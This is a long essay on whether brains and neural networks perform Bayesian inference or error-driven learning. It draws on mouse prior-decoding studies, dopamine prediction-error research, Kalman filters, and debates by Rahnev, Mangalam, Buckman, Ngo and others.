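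In a sampling code, the activity at any moment represents one value drawn from the posterior. The more the activity varies over time, the less certain the animal is. *Sampling-based Bayesian inference in recurrent circuits of stochastic spiking neurons* presents a model of how a circuit could draw such samples. In the model, connections among neurons store the prior, sensory input supplies the likelihood, and the randomness of the spikes produces the samples.

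According to *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, the variability of neural responses can change independently of their average in a sampling code, but the two rise and fall together in a population code. Kuo and Walker (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*, focus on where the prior is applied. In the classic population code, early sensory areas carry only the likelihood, and later areas apply the prior. In a sampling code, even early areas carry the posterior. If an animal's expectations change, responses in its early sensory areas to the same stimulus should therefore change under sampling and stay the same under the population code.

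Researchers have found some support for each. Kuo and Walker cite work showing that likelihoods decoded from the primary visual cortex help predict an animal's choice on each trial. *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences* reports that activity in the hippocampus, an area involved in navigation, was consistent with representing one location at a time and expressing uncertainty by varying that location. The activity showed no sign of a whole distribution at any single moment.

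Other recordings are consistent with both Bayes' rule and learning from errors. *A Biased Bayesian Inference for Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw four shapes in succession, each with a fixed weight as evidence about which of two targets would bring a reward. The firing rate of neurons rose linearly with the sum of the log likelihood ratios, as Bayes' rule requires if the targets start out equally likely. But a single unit could produce the same pattern by learning a weight for each of the ten possible shapes through error correction.

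### What decoding can show

For *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, researchers scanned people's brains and decoded the size of the payoffs they were looking at. Each trial gave a probability distribution, and the decoder tended to make larger errors when the distribution was wider (a correlation of about 0.33). Earlier studies of perception had found that such decoded uncertainty also predicts how random people's judgements are. Together, these findings are good evidence that the signal varies in precision and that the variation matters to behaviour. But the distribution is the researchers' own posterior about the payoff, given a noisy scan. *Sampling motion trajectories* points out that decoding noisy activity always gives a distribution, even if the brain represented only a single value.

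Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, describe a related mistake, the readout fallacy, which is to conclude that neurons compute a posterior because one can be decoded from their activity. A good enough decoder could compute a posterior from the light-sensitive cells of the eye, because their activity contains all the visual evidence, yet nobody thinks those cells apply Bayes' rule. They therefore add a second requirement. Besides carrying the posterior, a population that computes it should discard the details of its input that don't affect the posterior.

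They applied this test to small networks trained on tasks such as combining two cues. Earlier studies had concluded that these networks represented posteriors, but the networks failed the test because their hidden units had mostly recoded the input. A network can therefore behave near-optimally without a distinct representation of the posterior. The test may be too strict for a brain, which has reason to keep details that a later task might need. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker standard, under which a population may keep other information if a weighted sum of its activity gives the posterior.

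### What mice expect

The largest search for a prior in the brain comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that all run the same experiment. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre. According to *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, a correct turn earns water, and a wrong one brings a burst of noise and a two-second delay. For the first 90 trials, the pattern is equally likely to appear on either side. After that, it appears on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, and the favoured side switches with each new block. The mouse gets no signal that a new block has begun. On some trials the pattern has no contrast, so the screen is blank and the mouse can only go by which side has been more likely recently.

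Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, analysed recordings from 139 mice. The mice chose correctly on 58.7% of the blank trials, so they had learned something about the blocks. The researchers compared them with an observer who knows exactly how the blocks work and uses all the earlier trials to calculate the probability of each side, called the Bayes-optimal prior. If this observer chose each side with that probability, it would be right 61.1% of the time. The mice also took about twice as long as this observer to adjust after a change of block.

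Findling and colleagues then tried to decode the Bayes-optimal prior from activity in the half second before the pattern appeared. Slow drift in a recording can look like a slowly changing prior, so they repeated the analysis with 1,000 invented sequences of trials. They counted a recording only if the real sequence gave a better result than 95% of the invented ones. When they combined the recordings from each region, they found the prior in 73 of 242 brain regions (30%), where chance would have produced about 12. When they added images of activity across the surface of the cortex and used a stricter threshold, 58 regions (24%) still passed.

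Researchers could decode the mice's prior, meaning which side they expected, from regions that included the first visual relay in the brain, the primary visual cortex, areas that control movement and areas involved in decisions. Mice might lean or look towards the side they expect, which could produce such signals indirectly, so the researchers removed the part of the prior that they could predict from videos of posture and eye position. They could still decode the rest. The decoded prior also predicted which side the mouse would choose, most strongly on blank trials.

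The mice did not follow the Bayes-optimal prior, however. Findling and colleagues compared it with two running averages, one of the sides where the pattern had recently appeared and the other of the mouse's own recent choices. For most mice, the average of recent choices explained behaviour best. It follows the rule

new expectation of right = old expectation + α × (last choice − old expectation)

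where a choice of right counts as 1 and a choice of left as 0. The typical mouse's memory of its choices faded over about 5.5 trials, which corresponds to an α of about 0.18.

Averaging recent choices and Bayes-optimal inference give different results after a mistake. Suppose a mouse gives the right side a probability of 0.6, chooses right on a blank trial and hears the error noise, which means the correct side was left. An average of recent correct sides would fall to 0.49, and the Bayes-optimal prior would fall too. The average of recent choices would rise to 0.67, because the mouse chose right. Within a block, mice did worse after errors than after correct choices, as averaging recent choices implies. Choices that the researchers simulated from the mice's neural activity showed the same pattern. Neural activity also matched the running average of choices better than it matched the Bayes-optimal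 prior.

This counts against the mouse being an exact Bayesian about the blocks, since it ignores evidence it has just received. It also only partly supports error-driven learning. The rule has the form of a delta rule, but its target is the mouse's own choice, so reward and punishment play no part. The rule works because the pattern is visible on most trials, and the mouse's choice is then usually correct. With the typical mouse's rate of forgetting, the rule reduces accuracy by only 1.9% compared with the Bayes-optimal prior, and a defender of the Bayesian view can fairly call it an approximation that needs little computation.

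Findling and colleagues take the wide spread of the prior across the brain as evidence that the brain performs Bayesian inference through loops between areas, rather than adding the prior just before a decision. They could also decode the log odds of the prior from a weighted sum of neural activity, as a population code requires, but they couldn't say whether a sampling code would fit as well. The behavioural models they compared differed in how they learned the prior, but all of them multiplied it by a likelihood within each trial, so the study didn't test Bayes' rule against any other way of combining the prior with what the mouse saw.

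### Prediction errors and dopamine

Psychologists had a successful theory of error-driven learning long before they could record from so many neurons. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns about a cue, such as a light that comes before food, in proportion to how surprising the reward is:

change in a cue's strength = step size × (reward − sum of the strengths of all cues present)

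In the original version, the step size is the product of one number for the cue and another for the reward. The sum in the formula explains blocking, a result Leon Kamin had found in rats. If a light already perfectly predicts a reward of 1, and a tone then accompanies the light before the same reward, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the animal learns little or nothing about the tone, however often this is repeated.

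Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague connected this kind of error to the brain in 1997. Schultz had recorded from neurons in monkeys that release dopamine, a chemical that affects how connections between neurons change. At first, the neurons fired when the monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once a cue reliably came before the juice, they fired at the cue instead and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their activity dropped below its usual level at the moment it was due. The three researchers explained all this with an error that compares predictions at successive moments:

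error = reward now + predicted future reward now − previous prediction

When the juice is a surprise, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, the cue raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error at the cue is 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning as well as accompany it. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment in rats and used light to activate dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the cue they would otherwise have ignored.

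Recent work has challenged the theory that dopamine signals a prediction error. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times and found that the dopamine response grew with experience, whereas a prediction-error signal should have stayed level or shrunk. They proposed that animals look back from a reward to find what caused it, and that dopamine marks the events worth explaining. Luke Coddington and colleagues reported in 2023 that dopamine in their mice behaved more like a control on the speed of learning than like an error signal. The older theory still has strong support. In 2025 Lechen Qian and colleagues reduced the value of cues by giving mice extra rewards, and a prediction-error model explained the dopamine signals where the backward-looking theory did not.

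Even if dopamine signals prediction errors, the predictions may depend on inference. In a 2017 study by Clara Starkweather and colleagues, mice smelled an odour and then waited a varying time for water. When the water always came, later arrivals were less surprising and produced smaller dopamine responses, but when it came only 90% of the time, later arrivals produced larger responses. In the second case, the longer a mouse waited, the more likely it was that no water was coming on that trial, and the prediction errors reflected this changing belief. The finding suggests that the brain combines something like a posterior over hidden situations with error-driven learning about their value.

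Error correction can also produce a distribution without Bayes' rule. Suppose a neuron's prediction moves a fifth of the way towards a reward that is better than predicted, but only a tenth of the way towards one that is worse. If the reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the prediction will hover around 0.67. A neuron with the steps reversed will hover around 0.33. Will Dabney and colleagues found in 2020 that dopamine neurons in mice differ in roughly this way, and together they carry information about the whole range of rewards. The neurons can learn this distribution of outcomes in the world without a prior or a likelihood, so evidence that a brain represents a distribution is not by itself evidence that it uses Bayes' rule.

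### When an error-driven rule is Bayesian

The Kalman filter, a delta rule that many robots use, is an exact Bayesian learner if its assumptions about the noise are correct. Each observation makes the estimate more certain, so the next one changes the estimate less. If the quantity being estimated drifts, some uncertainty returns between observations, and the changes stop shrinking. Kalburge and Lengyel explain that the filter relies more on its old estimate when measurements are noisier, and more on the new observation when the world changes more.

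The table shows the steps for a filter that starts with a variance of 1 and receives observations with a noise variance of 1. In the last column, the quantity also drifts with a variance of 0.05 between observations.

| Observation | Step if the quantity is constant | Step if it drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.288 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.232 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.203 |
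| 20 | 0.048 | 0.200 |

In a world that drifts at the right rate, this Bayesian therefore ends up using a delta rule with a constant step of 0.2, like the one for the coin. A recording of neurons that correct their estimates by a fifth of each error could come from either kind of learner.

Changing how often the chances of reward shift can distinguish Bayesian learning from the Rescorla-Wagner rule. In 2007 Timothy Behrens and colleagues found that people revised their estimates in larger steps when those chances changed often, and that activity in a region at the front of the brain followed their estimate of how changeable the rewards were. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't adjust its step size this way. But in 1980 John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall had proposed a rule that would produce a similar pattern without using probabilities, because recent surprises increase its step size.

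With more than one cue, the filter also tracks how the uncertainties about their strengths are related. Suppose a light and a tone come together before a reward of 1. Starting from strengths of 0 with a variance of 1, and with a noise variance of 0.5, a Kalman filter gives each cue a strength of 0.4. The two estimates are now negatively correlated, so if one cue's true strength is higher than estimated, the other's is probably lower. If the light then comes alone before the same reward, its strength rises to 0.73 and the tone's falls to 0.18. The Rescorla-Wagner rule changes only cues that are present, so it leaves the tone's strength unchanged on that trial.

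David Shanks found in 1985 that people revise their judgement of a cue even when it is absent. This is better evidence for something like Bayesian updating than a shrinking step is. It is not decisive, because theorists later modified the Rescorla-Wagner rule to fit the result by giving absent cues a negative step, but the Kalman filter predicts the result without any modification.

### The case against a Bayesian mechanism

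In *The Bayesian brain* (2019), Rahnev complained that nobody had properly defined the term in his title. If it only means that people behave as if they used Bayes' rule, he argued, it isn't a claim about the brain. He would reserve the term for the claim that the brain's mechanisms use Bayes' rule, and he found no direct evidence that they do. Supporters of that claim usually argued from optimal behaviour, which non-Bayesian procedures can also produce.

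Rahnev also gave reasons to doubt that brains could work this way. A neuron's response to a tilted bar depends on the bar's colour and size, the lighting, the animal's alertness and dozens of other things, and a true Bayesian would have to average over all their possible values. Bayes' rule also needs a definite response to work from, but brain activity never stops, and there is no clear point where the response to one stimulus ends. Like other critics, he objected that the models take the list of hypotheses for granted.

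A brain that only approximates Bayesian inference could avoid much of the averaging by learning to ignore most of these influences. The population code can handle contrast, for example, without a separate calculation, because higher contrast makes all the visual neurons fire more, which narrows the likelihood. Rahnev's point about evidence is harder to answer. The mouse recordings have since shown that expectations are widespread in the brain and related to choices, but not that neurons combine them with the evidence using Bayes' rule.

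Mangalam objects more broadly that neural activity often includes rare, very large fluctuations, which a bell curve wouldn't produce, and that brain areas differ greatly in their wiring, which he thinks unlikely if they all followed one principle. Neither argument is strong. Bayes' rule works with any distribution, and Ma and colleagues' population code doesn't require bell-curve noise in the spikes. Very different circuits could carry out the same calculation. Mangalam also counts Ernst and Banks's experiment on sight and touch among the results that modellers fitted afterwards, even though Ernst and Banks had measured the reliability of each sense separately.

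His complaint about how researchers handle failed predictions is better supported. Predictive coding implies that neurons should respond less to an expected stimulus. When recordings from single neurons in monkeys didn't show this, supporters suggested that the effect might occur at another scale or only in certain tasks. Claims of optimality can also be uncertain. For forty years, researchers had taken the responses of certain cells in the blowfly's visual system as a classic case of neurons transmitting as much information as possible. Park and Pillow reanalysed the data and found that the goal of minimising a particular kind of error fitted better.

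Mangalam proposes an experiment to settle whether the brain literally applies Bayes' rule. Supporters of this claim would first name the neurons that encode the prior, the neurons that encode prediction errors, and exactly how the activity of each group should change. They would also choose one form of approximation and one prior for each condition, and couldn't later move the claim to another level of the brain. Researchers would train animals on a task with a known prior, for example with a bright stimulus on 80% of trials and a dim one on 20%. They would then vary both the prior and the reliability of the evidence while recording from the named neurons. If the activity didn't change as predicted, the claim would fail.

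Mangalam also expects defenders to answer that the brain only approximates Bayesian inference, that the theory describes the problem and not the neurons, and that revising a model after a failure is normal science. He replies that they must specify the approximation, and he calls sampling models a promising step in that direction. Defenders can also point out that the experiment requires neurons that signal prediction errors, which are part of predictive coding but not of population codes or sampling. A brain that used a population code could fail the test and still combine priors and likelihoods by Bayes' rule, so a negative result would refute only the model under test.

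The mouse study comes closest to Mangalam's experiment because the researchers varied both the prior and the visibility of the pattern, and recorded from much of the brain. But they searched 242 regions for the prior instead of naming one in advance, and they chose the running average because it fitted the mice's behaviour best. They also didn't test whether neurons multiply the prior by a likelihood. A prediction that the mice's neurons would follow the Bayes-optimal prior exactly would have failed.

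Kuo and Walker have designed an experiment with more of the precision that Mangalam asks for. It would test whether a likelihood code or a posterior code better fits the activity of early sensory neurons. An animal would judge the tilt of a pattern in two contexts, each with its own prior and its own cue. The priors must differ enough for the two codes to predict different activity, but overlap enough for the animal to see the same tilts in both contexts, so that the responses can be compared. Kuo and Walker derived a formula for how well any pair of priors would separate the codes, and checked it on simulated neurons. They also showed that existing recordings with a single context can't distinguish the codes. Nobody had run such an experiment when they published the design in March 2026. Both codes are Bayesian, so a test of Mangalam's claim would also need a non-Bayesian rival.

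## What the findings imply for Bayesian theories of intelligence

The argument from neural networks against Bayesian theories has three steps:

1. Neural networks are the best working model of intelligence.
2. Neural networks don't learn by Bayesian updating.
3. Therefore, Bayesian updating isn't the core of intelligence.

In *Where Bayes Falls Short*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman draws a conclusion about intelligence in general from how neural networks learn. He calls deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, "the best model we have for intelligence", and argues that Bayes' theorem can't explain most of what these networks learn. His conclusion follows only if other minds resemble these networks in the relevant way.

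### Buckman's unique student

Buckman imagines a school administrator who compares students' sprinting speeds with their test scores. Faster students score higher across the whole school but lower within each grade. Separating varsity athletes from everyone else makes the correlation positive again. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. Buckman explains that a correlation is a rule for revising a guess, and the right revision depends on what the guesser already knows.

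Buckman then introduces Manfred, a ninth-grader who is 6 feet 1 inch tall, weighs 143 pounds, owns an iguana and once got detention for lighting a fire with a magnifying glass. Nobody else fits this description, so the administrator has no group of similar students whose average could serve as a guess. The administrator could compare Manfred with all ninth-graders or only with tall ones, and the answers would differ. Buckman concludes that the Bayesian approach fails here. A neural network trained on every student's details doesn't need such a group, because it learns from the other students which details matter.

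Buckman accepts that a network given only a student's grade and speed would probably make the same prediction as a Bayesian, but he objects that most real cases are like Manfred's.

A reader replied that Buckman had mistaken one simple method for all of Bayesian statistics. In Bayesian regression, the hypotheses are about how each detail affects the score, so evidence from one student is relevant to all the others. Suppose the expected score is 70 points, plus *a* points for each standard deviation of speed above the average, plus *b* points for owning an iguana. The priors for *a* and *b* are both bell curves centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5, and individual scores vary around the expected score with a standard deviation of 10. Among 96 other students, none of whom has an iguana, scores rise by 3.125 points per standard deviation of speed. The prior lowers the estimate of *a*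 slightly, to 3.

Manfred is two standard deviations faster than average, so his expected score is 76, even if nobody else runs that fast. The data contain no information about *b*, so its estimate stays at zero and its uncertainty stays at 5 points. The iguana therefore leaves the forecast unchanged but raises the forecast's standard deviation from 10.2 to 11.4 points.

Bayesian inference therefore doesn't require identical cases. But somebody had to assume that speed has a straight-line effect, and nobody can write down a suitable formula for photographs or sentences. A neural network is a much more flexible model, and a Bayesian can use the same network by putting a prior over its weights. In the computationally intensive sampling experiment, this approach predicted better than a single trained network on ordinary test photographs. Buckman's example is therefore a better argument for flexible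 models than against Bayes' rule. Another reader pointed out that deep learning also involves arbitrary choices, since different network designs and settings give different results.

The practical objection to Bayesian networks is how much computation they need. In the dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, one participant calls machine learning an absolute victory for frequentism, arguing that Bayesian methods need far more computation for the same or worse results.

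This supports premise 2 as a description of how engineers train networks, since gradient descent never multiplies a prior by a likelihood. But the premise is only partly right about what training produces. On simple image tasks, gradient descent found particular functions about as often as their approximate posterior probabilities predicted, though the match was much weaker when a fifth of the labels were random. The premise also leaves out in-context learning, where small networks' forecasts have come very close to Bayesian ones.

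### The case for error-driven learning

Premise 1 rests mainly on what artificial networks can do. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) also argues that brains learn in a similar way, by what it calls direct fit. Both adjust huge numbers of connections to fit huge numbers of examples, without working out the rules behind the examples. A cubic millimetre of human cortex has about 300 million adjustable connections.

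Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,000 weights on 10,000 points from a regular wave, all with x between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range as well as the true formula did, but failed outside it. They then trained the same network on an irregular, randomly generated curve between −15 and 15. No simple formula describes this curve, yet the network predicted new points on it accurately. A learner that has sampled the world widely enough seldom needs to go beyond its experience. They expect a face-recognition network trained only on Western faces to do badly with East Asian ones, a bias people also show towards unfamiliar groups.

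Direct fit explains some human results well. When people searched for a hidden coin, they adjusted almost correctly to new amounts of scatter within the range they had practised, and much less well outside it. The number game is harder for direct fit to explain, because people settled on "multiples of 10" after only four examples. A supporter of direct fit can answer that those people had years of experience with numbers, but that experience then serves as a prior.

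Hasson and colleagues say the constraints that stop a large network from fitting noise effectively impose a prior, and that genes may impose very strong priors. They also accept that people can discover general laws and apply them in unfamiliar situations, which direct fit doesn't yet explain.

Rothschild draws a more modest conclusion in favour of associationism, the view that people and animals learn by gradually adjusting associations in response to experience. He is impressed by how many different problems engineers have turned into error correction. To build an image generator, they add noise to pictures and train a network to predict the noise. The network can then produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In chess, the result comes only after many moves, so engineers train a network to predict how promising each position is, using its own later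 predictions as targets. Rothschild counts both as supervised learning because every prediction has a target to compare it with.

Neural networks use the same rule to change their weights whether they are learning vision, language or games. Bayesians also have a single account of learning, but Rothschild points out that each subject area needs its own hypotheses and priors. The networks' shared rule is a strong point in favour of the associationist view.

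Rothschild concedes that the finished system can do things that don't look associationist. Its success also depends on elaborate designs, such as the transformer's attention heads, that earlier associationists never imagined. A shared learning rule is compatible with inborn expectations about numbers, space or other agents, so the success of networks doesn't show that minds start out blank. He also leaves open whether AI is a good model of human learning, since networks train on far more data than any person encounters.

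Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects the comparison with supervised learning. "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025). Squirrels, he pointed out, see what happens and what their actions lead to, but nobody shows them the right action.

Rothschild agrees that nature provides no labelled examples, but he argues that animals can get targets from experience, because the next moment shows whether the last prediction was right. He cites dopamine signals as suggestive evidence, though neuroscientists still disagree about what those signals mean.

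Sutton's and Rothschild's positions are closer than they sound. Sutton accepts that animals learn to predict and learn by trial and error, and Rothschild's broad definition of supervised learning covers much of both. Sutton mainly objects to treating the imitation of people as the foundation of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. This challenges premise 1 if "neural networks" means language models, but it doesn't support Bayesian theories, because Sutton's alternative is also error-driven.

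Patel later wrote that no machine learning method describes human learning perfectly, and suggested that supervised learning may be to human cultural learning as planes are to birds. The comparison also exposes the gap in the original argument. Just as planes that fly without flapping don't show that birds do the same, networks that gain many intelligent abilities through gradient descent don't show that every mind relies on it.

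### Bayes as the problem and networks as the mechanism

In 2024, Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues argued that the success of neural networks does not undermine Bayesian models, because the two belong to different levels of analysis. In Marr's terms, Bayesian models belong to the computational level and neural networks to the levels below it. Griffiths and his colleagues give Bayes' rule a role like that of aerodynamics, which applies to both planes and birds and was not undermined by the discovery of muscles and feathers.

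They also argue that Bayesian models can help explain networks. In 2023 Tom McCoy, Griffiths and colleagues predicted that GPT-4, then one of the leading language models, would do better when the correct answer was a common piece of text, even on tasks where the answer didn't depend on probability. A Bayesian with uncertain evidence leans towards answers with a high prior probability, and a model trained on text should have a strong prior for common text. The prediction was correct. GPT-4 counted letters more accurately when there were 30 than 29, and 30 appears over four times as often as 29 in ordinary text.

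This was a successful prediction, but anyone who thinks that language models absorb the frequencies of words could have made it without Bayes' rule.

The defence is weaker when applied to failures. Griffiths and his colleagues suggest that systematic departures from the Bayesian ideal could reflect approximate inference with limited resources. If a model gives recent coin flips too much weight, a theorist could call it a Bayesian with a poor memory. If it gives them too little, the theorist could attribute the error to a strong prior. An account that can explain either result afterwards does not predict which one will occur. Scientific American's *Are Brains Bayesian?* describes a conference where participants raised the same worry about theories of the brain, asking whether their many degrees of freedom make them almost trivial. The remedy is again to specify the approximation in advance.

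A reader of *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* offered a more mathematical defence, based on theorems by the statistician Abraham Wald. One forecasting method dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in at least one case. Wald showed that, apart from some technical exceptions, a method is undominated if and only if it is equivalent to a Bayesian method with some prior.

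Wald's theorems match a method to Bayesian inference only if no other method dominates it, meaning does at least as well in every case and better in some. Trained networks may not meet that condition. Averaging Qwen2.5's coin forecasts over different orders of the earlier flips reduced its expected loss. Since every order is equally likely whatever the coin's bias, the averaged forecasts dominate the original ones. The theorems also don't specify how a method works internally or which prior it matches, and that prior could be absurd.

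### Deep learning as cheap Solomonoff induction

Another defence challenges premise 2 more directly, by arguing that training a large network is a tractable approximation to Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable ideal that favours short programs. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) proposes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms that explain the data. If so, the success of networks would be evidence for a Bayesian ideal.

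The argument treats a network's weights as a kind of program. If all programs are 100 bits long and a simple rule needs only 20 bits, the other 80 can take any values, so 2⁸⁰ programs follow the rule. A rule that needs 30 bits has only 2⁷⁰ programs, about a thousandth as many. A program chosen at random is therefore much more likely to follow the simpler rule, even though every program has the same prior probability. In the same way, simple functions tend to occupy more of a network's weight space than complicated ones.

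Two mathematical results support parts of this account. *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) proved that adding layers to a simplified machine moves its outputs towards the probabilities that Solomonoff induction assigns, until the machine becomes so deep that its outputs collapse to "true" and "false". *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derived a limit on prediction errors that holds even when new data differ from the training data. However, this limit applies to Bayesian learning on networks, and neither result shows that gradient descent finds the solutions Solomonoff induction would favour.

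Gradient descent can have great difficulty finding a rule that a fairly short program can state. Suppose there are 100 random yes-or-no inputs, and the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of 50 particular ones are "yes". The program is short because 100 bits are enough to identify the relevant inputs, and ordinary algebra can find the rule from slightly more than 100 examples. Gradient descent struggles because a guess that includes 49 of the 50 relevant inputs does no better than chance, so there is no slope to follow toward the correct rule.

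Solomonoff induction would find the rule after a limited number of errors. The idea that networks approximate it therefore captures their preference for simplicity but is misleading about what they can learn. A better theory would also have to predict which simple rules gradient descent can reach by small improvements.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), use Solomonoff induction differently, as a target for trained networks. They use gradient descent to train networks whose predictions, once training is finished, should match those of Solomonoff's method. The training data come from universal computers, which can run any program, so that the networks learn to predict a very broad range of patterns from context. A network that reached the lowest possible expected loss on such data would be a Bayesian forecaster.

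### Ngo's criticisms of the ideal

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that the ideal Bayesian is a good guide to real thinking. In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), he imagines an AI that is only a gigantic table listing the best action for every sequence of inputs that could occur in the next million years. It would behave perfectly for that long, but studying it would reveal little about how anything thinks. He says the same of the ideal Bayesian, which has to simulate every possible universe.

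Ngo also argues that the Bayesian ideal is a bad guide for people. An ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis. It also gains nothing from making predictions in advance, because it will interpret the results correctly anyway. A person who imitated these habits would waste time and find it easier to explain away failures. In Ngo's view, the good advice that people associate with Bayes, such as starting from base rates and changing one's mind often, can be justified without the ideal.

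One reader replied that the ideal Bayesian is like a Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine whose efficiency no real engine running between the same temperatures can exceed. Bayesian forecasts set a similar limit on tasks whose prior and likelihood are known, so researchers could measure how far small transformers fell short of it. The comparison is less useful for ordinary text, because nobody knows what the best forecast would be.

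Another reader had used the ideal to find a mistake in a company's spelling checker. The program used a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable exponents, and staff had let them differ because that seemed to fit the data better. The reader saw no good reason for the difference, investigated, and found that some of the test data had also been used in training. This is only one case, but it shows that an ideal can be a useful check even when nobody can follow it exactly.

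In 2024 Ngo added that Bayesians are wrong to treat every hypothesis as either true or false. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which rules out mountains. He thinks people should instead judge whole models by how closely they match reality. He also argues that most scientific work is building models, whereas Bayes' rule mainly helps to choose between existing ones.

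A critic answered that Bayesians can handle vague words by treating the speaker's meaning as another unknown, and can express an approximation as a margin of error. These replies deal fairly well with the objection about vague and approximate claims. They do little to answer the second objection, that Bayesianism on its own offers little help with building models, and the critic agreed with that point. Neural networks make the second objection more pressing, because gradient descent can build useful representations that no designer has listed as hypotheses.

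### Slow training and fast inference

The findings fit best with a two-stage view, in which slow, error-driven training builds a system whose fast inference is sometimes close to Bayesian. For example, when a network is trained on thousands of sequences of flips from the box of two coins, its forecasts slowly settle near the Bayesian ones. After training, its weights stay fixed, but its forecast still rises from 0.625 to 0.65 as soon as it reads a head from a new coin, although no step of training used Bayes' rule.

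The findings suggest that neural networks approximate Bayesian inference only some of the time. Small networks came close to Bayesian forecasts on many tasks where the training data favored such forecasts, but they failed on some tasks that required combining two steps. Large language models' predictions drifted without new evidence, and the models updated poorly in long games, although some calculated posteriors almost perfectly when they could reason in writing.

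Sutton's criticism of language models makes this view harder to apply to animals, which have no separate training period and keep learning throughout their lives. In his interview with Patel, he said that language models don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that a model working on a maths problem can detect that its approach is wrong and try another. They disagree partly about what counts as learning, since the model's weights stay fixed while its behaviour adapts to what it has just written.

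The two stages are better understood as two timescales, because an animal could do both kinds of learning at once, at different speeds. The mice that waited for water after smelling an odour may be an example, since their prediction errors seemed to depend on a quickly changing belief about whether water was coming.

The two-stage view supports the claim that error-driven learning is the core of intelligence, if "core" means the process that builds a mind. The same basic training method produces some artificial networks that are nearly Bayesian on some tasks and others that aren't. All of these networks learn by correcting errors, and Bayesian inference is one possible result. Buckman's conclusion is fairly strong in this sense, at least for artificial minds.

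If "core" means the process that runs in a finished mind, his conclusion doesn't follow, because a network trained by gradient descent may still make inferences that closely match Bayes' rule. Bayesian theory is also needed to explain the result of training. Gradient descent explains how the network's forecast moved to 0.65, but the forecast stopped there because 0.65 is the posterior predictive probability.

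### Consequences for the ideal, behaviour and mechanism

Finding networks that don't follow Bayes' rule can't refute it as an ideal, just as a gambler's success with inconsistent bets can't refute the argument for consistency. People who reject the ideal do so on other grounds. *I was of three minds, / Like a tree*, for example, denies that Bayesianism is a norm of any kind.

But the findings from neural networks weaken the practical advice that people might draw from the Bayesian ideal. Sampling the posterior more accurately doesn't always improve predictions. On corrupted photographs, the most accurate sampling did worse than ordinary training. A Bayesian can blame the prior and likelihood, and may well be right, but a designer then still has to choose a good model, however well they approximate the posterior. The findings are also compatible with Yudkowsky's much weaker claim, since ordinary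 error correction already satisfies it.

The claim that all intelligent systems behave as if they were Bayesian is easier to refute, since a single capable system that doesn't is a counterexample. Language models whose predictions depend on the order of coin flips are capable and aren't exact Bayesian learners. A defender can instead claim that intelligent systems are approximately Bayesian, but then has to state how large an error would count against the claim. That threshold might reasonably vary by task, so it is more informative to ask which systems are close to Bayesian, on which tasks and after how much training.

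Generic neural networks trained by simple error correction came close to optimal on perceptual tasks. This weakens the case for inferring a Bayesian mechanism from near-optimal behaviour. But artificial networks can't show whether brains represent priors and likelihoods and combine them by Bayes' rule.

A mechanism built by error correction can still be Bayesian. Gemma 4, for example, learned through training to apply Bayes' rule step by step when it reasons in writing. Brains might have acquired Bayesian circuits in a similar way, through learning or evolution.
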